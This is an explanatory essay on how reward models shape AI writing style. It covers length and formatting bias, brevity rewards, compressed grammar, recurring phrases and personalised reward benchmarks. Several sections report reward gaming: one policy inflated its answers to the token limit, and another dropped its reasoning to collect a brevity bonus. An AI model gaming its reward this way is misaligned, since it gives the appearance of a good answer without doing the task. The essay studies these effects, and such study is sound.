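In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter language model to answer open-ended questions. They used the same questions and training method for every copy, but a different reward for each.

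One reward came from GRM-llama-3B, a general reward model trained on preference pairs from the Skywork collection. Another came from PrefBERT, a much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained on quality ratings from 1 to 5. It compares each answer with a reference answer. The remaining two came from older formulas. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference, and BERTScore measures how closely its meaning matches.

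GPT-4 and four human annotators rated the results from 1 to 5. The last column gives the share of answers in which a program detected Markdown formatting, such as headings or lists.

| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | People gave 4 or 5 | Words per answer | Formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 | 28.9% |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 | 66.8% |
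| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 | 81.3% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 | 24.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 | 21.9% |

GPT-4 rated the model trained on the general reward model and the one trained on PrefBERT almost equally, but people rated the first far lower, and lower than the model before any training. By step 60, the model trained on the general reward model was writing answers up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its reward stopped rising. The limit would have cut off some of those answers, which may be why the annotators called them incomplete as well as verbose.

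The human evidence has some weaknesses. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, and although they couldn't see the models' names, a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. Both their instructions and GPT-4's also listed conciseness as a criterion. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 must be a mistake, because its ratings on the three sets of questions were all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). Correcting it would widen the gap between the two models.

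Because only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the general reward model caused the growth in length, though each reward seems to have had only one training run at this size. The Skywork-trained models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only mildly preferred longer answers. If GRM-llama-3B's preference was similarly mild, training on it still led to answers of the maximum length.

The experiment is weaker evidence that PrefBERT is a better measure of good style, because its reference answers indicate how long an answer should be, and the general reward model has no such guide. Training on PrefBERT kept length under control but nearly tripled the use of formatting. This may have been an improvement, since the annotators often praised formatted answers as readable, but the policy still moved a long way towards one style.

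### Rewarding concise reasoning

Developers can also reward brevity directly. Language models that reason through mathematics problems often repeat steps or recheck results. A common remedy is to add a bonus for brevity to the reward for a correct answer, but a model can earn that bonus by leaving out the reasoning.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, found this when they trained models with a length bonus of this kind, the cosine reward. Asked to solve the inequality x²/(x − 3)² ≥ 0, one model simply printed the correct interval, with no explanation. They call this length collapse. Their alternative is a reward model for conciseness. One large language model wrote a concise and a redundant version of each solution, and another scored the versions from 0.1 to 1. Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller network to predict those scores. The reward for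 the policy is

reward = R × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the conciseness score, and α sets its weight. The term s shrinks during training, and d is larger for easier questions. For example, if training is halfway done, α is 1, and the policy answers a question correctly half the time, a correct solution with a conciseness score of 0.9 gets a reward of about 3.0, and one with a score of 0.3 gets about 1.7. A wrong solution gets 0, however short it is.

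The table shows accuracy and average solution length over five sets of test questions.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3%, 745 tokens | 15.9%, 697 tokens |
| With cosine length reward | 33.7%, 463 tokens | 9.5%, 9 tokens |
| With Kimi length reward | 35.9%, 424 tokens | 13.3%, 98 tokens |
| With conciseness model | 42.5%, 597 tokens | 16.4%, 425 tokens |

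The conciseness model shortened solutions less than the simple length rewards did, but without their loss of accuracy. The evidence for shorter solutions is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Wang and colleagues report an 8.1% relative improvement in accuracy for the Qwen model, but this is only 3.2 percentage points and depends heavily on two of the five tests. On AMC-23, which has only 40 questions, the model solved 22 instead of 17, while its accuracy fell slightly on the much larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

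The bonus depended on correctness, as in the proof-shortening system, where an invalid proof earned nothing. But no person judged whether these solutions were easier to follow. The instructions for scoring conciseness favoured mathematical notation over words and treated extra checks as a fault. A student might want both the words and the checks, so a model could score well by writing brief solutions that are harder to follow.

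### How a charge for length changes grammar

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested how a length penalty affects individual sentences. English speakers can often choose between a longer and a shorter form, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". They are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

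The researchers trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. Its reward was

reward = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

A program scored correctness and format, each as 0 or 1, and the reward included no human preferences. The program accepted both the short and long forms, so the penalty per token, λ, was the only reason to choose one over the other.

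Some models were trained with a penalty for departing from the starting model, with β set to 0.04, and others without one. As in the earlier example of lists, the best possible policy with the penalty multiplies the starting odds of the short form by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. When the short form saves one token, its odds rise by a factor of about 1.3 if λ is 0.01 and about 12 if λ is 0.1. The trained models broadly followed this pattern, choosing the short form more often as λ rose.

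Without the penalty, nothing limits the change except the length of training. At a λ of 0.01, leaving out "that" earned only a hundredth of the reward for a correct sentence, yet the models chose the short form more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions where "that" is optional. When λ was zero, the preference for the short form ranged from 0% to 100% across runs that differed only in their random seed. Training could evidently push a model towards either form by chance, and a λ of 0.01 was enough to make it favour the short one.

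The habit spread to some constructions that the models had not trained on, such as omitting "that" after "sure" and "so", as in "spoke slowly so we could follow along". Of four less closely related constructions, only the possessive changed. Models trained without the penalty came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". The experiment therefore shows some generalisation, but not a broad shift towards dense writing.

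The short forms in this experiment are also ordinary English, and most readers would understand them easily. The length penalty removed the choice between short and long forms, which people make according to context. Clark and colleagues studied released models to explore the separate question of whether stronger pressure toward brevity makes text hard to read.

### Signs of compression in released models

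They looked for features that psychologists have linked to difficulty in reading. The examples below come from the models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it may be hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "one of the best genres you could pick" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may first take the word for a noun |
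| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The verb usually has a living subject |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Distant related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
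| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

Clark and colleagues studied nine recent models: four from Anthropic, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each held ten conversations with a simulated user, looked for bugs in five software projects and wrote 70 school essays. The researchers compared the conversations with film subtitles, the coding replies with posts on Stack Exchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American students. They also tested five smaller open models.

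In essays, all nine recent models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and they also paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things more often. The study had no human figures for these two features in conversation or coding. In conversation, most of the models also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than film dialogue does, and they placed related words farther apart. Film dialogue is an imperfect standard because characters seldom explain things like how to buy a house or learn the guitar.

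To keep the meaning fixed, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the difficult features became less common, so the models could usually have expressed the same content in easier words. But machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original. The researchers don't report doing the same with the human texts, which would have shown how much of the change came from translation itself. Sentences from the small Llama models changed much less than those from the recent ones, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

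*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimated reading times and predicted that people would spend longer per word on AI-generated text than on comparable human text. The AI-generated text used longer and less common words. Its words were also 6.5% more predictable from context, by a measure called surprisal, which seems to conflict with the rare word sequences that Clark and colleagues found. But the two studies measured predictability differently, and a word can be easy to predict from a whole paragraph even if it seldom follows the word before it. Both studies suggest that AI-generated text is harder to read, but neither tested this with readers.

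Clark and colleagues suggest that the dense style comes from training on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. Such training rewards a correct result whether or not the explanation is clear, and limits on how much text a model can process may favour compression. In one comparison of three versions of the open model Olmo, the difficult features were least common in the base model, more common in the version trained to follow instructions, and most common in the version trained to reason. This fits their suggestion, but the versions differ in more than one respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

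Human preferences are a less likely source of dense prose, since training on them has usually made answers longer. Raters also preferred plain words to jargon when Bharadwaj and colleagues gave them the choice. A model can therefore end up writing dense prose even if every rater likes plain prose, because another part of its training favours compression. The style isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, although the difference was clear in only eight.

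### A chat model tuned to win votes

Llama 4 Maverick is more direct evidence of the influence of human preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental chat version of the model in Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to human preferences. The version Meta released to the public ranked about thirty places lower when the site added it.

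The gap suggests that tuning for conversation can win many votes without a new generation of model. It doesn't show how Meta did the tuning. The company might have trained a reward model on votes, selected example answers in the style that visitors liked, or combined several methods. Style alone may not explain the gap, since the two versions may also have differed in the substance of their answers. Chatbot Arena's style adjustment can account for length and formatting, but not for everything that makes an answer sound friendly.

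### Stock phrases that fade and others that replace them

People often complain about particular words in AI writing. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that Juzek and Ward identified words, such as "delve", that ChatGPT used more than human authors did and that had also become more common in scientific papers. Clark and colleagues cite Juzek and Ward's work as evidence that RLHF may contribute to this overuse. The same words have also become more common in conversational podcasts, where a language model is unlikely to have written what people say, so the human usage that models are compared with is also changing.

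Newer models have largely dropped some of these habits and acquired others. In *AI Tells*, a report from the marketing firm Graphite, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a group of well-known AI words, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did, which fits the rise of "rather than" in scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

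Druck also found large changes between successive models. Druck identified about 3,700 overused words and phrases in Astra's articles, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and only 45% of the phrases overused by either model were overused by both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

These figures come from a marketing firm and are not peer-reviewed, although Graphite has published the data for others to check. The largest ratios can also make a phrase seem more common than it is. If a phrase appears twice in 10,000 human articles and 210 times in 10,000 model articles, the ratio is 105, but most readers of a single article would never see it. The difference in corrective phrases is more noticeable because people use those phrases fairly often.

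A reward model could produce this kind of turnover. Suppose it gives a small bonus to answers that sound careful, and a developer penalises one phrase that has become notorious. The policy could still get the bonus by using another phrase that sounds careful. Zamaraeva and colleagues saw a similar substitution when a model revising its own papers replaced some uses of "rather than" with "X, not Y". But new training data, different instructions or a change in how the developer generates examples could also cause turnover, and phrase counts can't distinguish between these causes.

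## What designers ask for, and how far the learned taste matches it

Developers probably did not want their models to repeat "delve" or "rather than". Whether such a habit counts as a failure of training depends on what the developer wanted, and OpenAI publishes some of what it wants from its models.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, including how they should write. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the defaults in the first edition, from 2024. When OpenAI introduced a later edition, it said its style guidance aims for "clarity and usability". Clarity is close to plainness and efficiency is related to brevity, but neither phrase mentions elegance. Being thorough usually takes more words than being efficient, so the model has to judge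 the balance.

In the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a guideline is an instruction that context can override even if the user never mentions the instruction. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines. A reward model that added the same bonus to every list, whatever the user had asked for, could not account for these exceptions.

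OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary of changes in the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers relationships with teenage users, false premises and honesty about a model's limits. It lists no change to the guidance on length or formatting, though it also mentions unspecified small edits.

The Spec is a goal for OpenAI's models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect the document, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) again presented it as a target. On the same day in March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) announced a set of tests for measuring how well models follow the Spec.

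Developers also give raters instructions, as when OpenAI asked InstructGPT raters to value clear language and mark down long, rambling answers. A reward model trained on those raters' choices could still learn to reward length if longer answers tended to be more complete. Different instructions would produce a different taste. The WritingPreferenceBench scale, for example, favoured flair over simplicity.

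### Three standards for calling a taste a bias

Calling a reward model biased requires a standard that its scores should have matched. Researchers often use raters' choices, as in the miscalibration rate. Other possible standards are what people say they value after thinking about it and what the designer intended.

Suppose a user writes three paragraphs about whether to leave a secure job for a friend's new company, and the model replies with an unrequested bulleted list of pros and cons. Of 100 raters who compare the list with a prose answer that makes the same points, 65 choose the list because it is easier to scan. A reward model that scores the list higher has correctly predicted the majority's choice.

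Now suppose the same raters reread both answers a week later, and most say the prose was more useful. The prose explained that the lower salary would matter less if the user had savings, while the list put salary and savings in separate bullets. The reward model's score is then wrong by the standard of reflection. Whether it is wrong by the designer's standard depends on how OpenAI interprets its rules. The user's conversational prose might count as a cue to reply in prose, or OpenAI might consider the list more usable. If the user had asked what to pack for a camping trip, a list would probably satisfy all three standards.

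A designer can also want something that its reward model penalises. OpenAI's first Spec included "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, yet the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested became much less accurate when a correct answer began with an admission of doubt. OpenAI presumably wants a model to express doubt only when it has reason to, so the two don't directly conflict, but a reward model that penalises all hedging would discourage justified hedging too.

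None of these standards is always the right one. Raters may choose quickly, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Designers have their own interests, such as limiting the cost of generating long answers. For an earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its proposed rules. Such studies are one way to compare the designer's intentions with people's considered views. However, someone who approves of a rule about brevity may still choose the longer answer when they see one.

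### Whether liking longer answers is a mistake

Researchers usually treat a reward model's preference for length as an error to remove. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a method for removing it, but questioned this assumption in their discussion of limitations. They point out that people often prefer detailed answers, which take more space, and that users sometimes ask for long ones. It may therefore be correct for reward to depend partly on length.

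Hu and colleagues made a related argument about LLM judges in 2024. They divided what makes an answer win into desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, while information mass is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length. On this view, a judge that favours a long answer may be responding to the information in it.

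The method that Zhao and colleagues developed would remove some of that legitimate preference along with the error. They train a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone, which gives a curve. They then train the reward model further on this loss:

loss = preference loss + |correlation between score and predicted score from length|

The second term penalises any tendency of the scores to follow the curve, whether it comes from padding or useful detail. The first term rewards that tendency when the length of an answer helps to predict people's choices.

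The reward models were trained on choices from HH-RLHF and tested on about 5,000 other pairs of answers. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters.

| Reward model | All pairs | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
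| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The correction made the models more accurate on pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer and less accurate on pairs where they preferred the longer one. The changes in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, so the raters' choices give little reason to prefer either version. Unequal accuracy in the last two columns doesn't prove that a model is biased. If longer answers are better slightly more often than not, a model that is unsure about a pair should lean towards the longer answer, which will make it more accurate on the pairs where the longer answer won.

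Using the scores to choose answers gives stronger evidence that some of the preference was an error. Zhao and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Correcting the Gemma model shortened the chosen answers from an average of 179 tokens to 123 and raised their win rate from 65.8% to 67.8%. Correcting the Qwen model shortened them from 148 tokens to 125 and raised their win rate from 73.8% to 76.4%. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so its bias would have worked against this result, but the comparison included no human judges.

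The people Bharadwaj and colleagues asked usually chose the shorter version of an answer, even though the longer one often contained more information. Extra information doesn't always make an answer better, because readers may already know it or not need it.

In the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted, the reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. One possible explanation is that a 20-token answer often leaves out something the user needs, while a 300-token answer may not gain much by growing to 400. The curve can't confirm this, because the answers also differ in quality. Researchers could test it by having people judge pairs of answers that differ in either information or length, but not both.

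### What a single score does with raters who disagree

Raters' choices might not reflect a single taste, even if everyone agreed to use them as the standard. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when a standard reward model can't tell which rater made each choice, it learns to rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others. The result assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each output any score.

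Suppose a dataset contains a terse answer, a plain one and an ornate one, and 60% of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the plain answer first, then the ornate one, then the terse one.

| Answer | Wins against terse | Wins against plain | Wins against ornate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Ornate | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

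The terse answer beats each of the others in a direct vote, but the plain answer has the most wins in total, so the reward model scores the plain answer highest. This happens because, at the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual totals.

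Solving these equations gives the plain answer a score 0.31 higher than the terse one. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose the plain answer, but only 40% do.

Including the ornate answer causes this reversal, even though every rater prefers the plain answer to the ornate one. If the dataset contained only the terse and plain answers, the terse one would score 0.41 higher. A reward model's apparent taste for plainness can therefore depend on which bad alternatives the dataset includes.

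The Borda ranking may be fair. No rater puts the plain answer last, while 40% put the terse one last, so a developer who could show everyone only one answer might reasonably pick the plain one. But a chatbot can give different users different answers, and the reward model would then need information about each user's preferences.

### Whether reward models follow a stated preference

Three recent tests gave reward models information about the preferred style or the user. The table shows the best accuracy in each condition. Random guessing would score 25% in the choice among four answers and 50% in all other cases.

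| Test | Information given | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVALUESTEER | Full profile of values and style | about 75% |
| EVALUESTEER | Only the relevant preferences | over 99% |
| RMGAP, two answers | A prompt that calls for one style | 70.0% |
| RMGAP, four answers | A prompt that calls for one style | 49.3% |
| Personalized RewardBench | Nothing about the user | 72–76% |
| Personalized RewardBench | The user's own criteria | 98–99% |

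In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 imaginary users by pairing 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of style preferences. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 questions on topics such as religion and family, then rewrote them to be verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. The verbose versions averaged 218 words and the concise ones 49. The researchers tested two Skywork scalar reward models and four LLM judges.

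With a full profile of roughly 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly in that condition. Still, the gap shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant preference among the others.

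Without any profile, five of the six models leaned towards the verbose versions, while Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured the concise ones. The models also tended to favour the versions that were harder to read, which had an average reading grade of about 22, compared with 11 for the easier ones. This is a clearer lean against plainness than Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon. But EVALUESTEER doesn't record which versions people would choose, so it can't show how far the models' preferences depart from human taste.

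When the instructions didn't say whether style or values should take priority, the models chose the answer with the right style over the one with the right values more often than the reverse, by an average of 33 percentage points. The result held in a smaller test with four statements of each kind. A reward model can therefore respond to a stated style and still choose an answer whose content the user would reject. Having LLM judges reason in writing helped some of them follow values but helped less with style.

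*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the user's request to indicate which style of answer is preferred. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a separate request to suit each answer. One task is to explain what armed robbery is. A formal, terse answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a community workshop for teenagers.

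The most accurate scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the intended answer higher in 70.0% of comparisons and highest among all four answers 49.2% of the time. A much larger LLM judge, with 235 billion parameters, did about equally well, at 69.8% and 49.3%.

When Zhou and Li paraphrased each request twice, the scalar model was far more stable than the large judge. It ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings in 58.0% of cases, compared with 16.3% for the judge. But stability is useful only if the model also responds to the request, since a model that ignored the request would give the same ranking every time.

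A score of 70% may also understate what these models can do. Language models created both the requests and the answers, so a second answer might sometimes have suited the request just as well. People inspected a fifth of the tasks, but Zhou and Li don't report how often a person choosing independently would agree with the intended answer.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with about five criteria for what that user wanted in an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Many of the criteria concern content. In the paper's example, a user with a problem at work wants advice on talking to a supervisor, and the rejected answer covers only technical matters.

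The main results don't test whether reward models follow a stated preference, because the models were given neither the criteria nor the user's history. Without that information, 72–76% is quite high. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Small differences in quality may also have helped, since human annotators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6.

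Adding the user's history directly to the prompt made the models less accurate. Training another model to turn the history into a short list of likely criteria restored the original accuracy and often improved on it. Given the real criteria, Gemini-3-Flash reached 98–99%, but it had also written the answers from those criteria.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models relied on superficial features of the wording. They paraphrased every answer, and the average accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy should have dropped more if the models had depended on particular phrases, so this is good evidence that they didn't. They could still have relied on features such as length or organisation, which can survive a paraphrase.

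Two other results make the conclusion less secure. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, identified the preferred answer 61–65% of the time. The preferred and rejected answers therefore differed in style, and some reward models did only slightly better than these classifiers. The accuracies before paraphrasing also don't match the paper's main results. Skywork-V2-8B averages 62.0% in the paraphrase test and 68.5% in the main results, a larger difference than any paraphrasing produced.

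A reward model that follows users' preferences on a benchmark may not train a policy that follows them. Ma and colleagues used each of six scalar reward models to train a copy of a small policy, then ranked the policies by how well their answers met users' criteria. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the reward models' benchmark ranking, and with six models that could easily be chance. The smallest InternLM2 reward model was the least accurate on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. They trained the policies without a penalty for departing from the starting model, so errors in the reward models could have had a large effect.

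### Writing the taste down

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output. Unlike a score learned from people's choices, it lets a developer state a preference directly, and other people can read it and object. The developer can also change the criteria to suit the task, favoring brevity in a summary and detail in a tutorial.

LLM judges seem better at applying a clear standard than at guessing one. One judge applied specific criteria well in *From Coarse to Fine*, and another did so in Personalized RewardBench when it received the users' own criteria.

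The person who writes the rubric can still get the standard wrong. For example, Wang and colleagues' instructions for scoring concise reasoning penalised extra checks that a student might want. People can at least see this choice by reading the rubric, whereas a reward model trained on 100,000 preference pairs could learn the same preference without anyone noticing.

Rubrics can also encourage long answers. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of five topics covered. An answer that covers all five scores 5, while one that leaves out the least important scores 4, even if the omission makes it clearer. A point for brevity would make up for only one missing topic, so the developer still has to decide how much brevity is worth.

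Elegance is harder to put into a rubric than length or plainness. A criterion such as "uses no more machinery than the problem needs" is easy to write, but applying it requires knowledge of what the problem needs. A judge told only to reward elegance would have to rely on its learned taste, which may not match that of experts. Developers could collect preference pairs in which experts cite the sentence or step that decided their choice, then use those reasons to make the rubric more specific. Experts will still disagree, as the mathematicians did about a celebrated proof, so the developer would have to decide whose idea of elegance to use.
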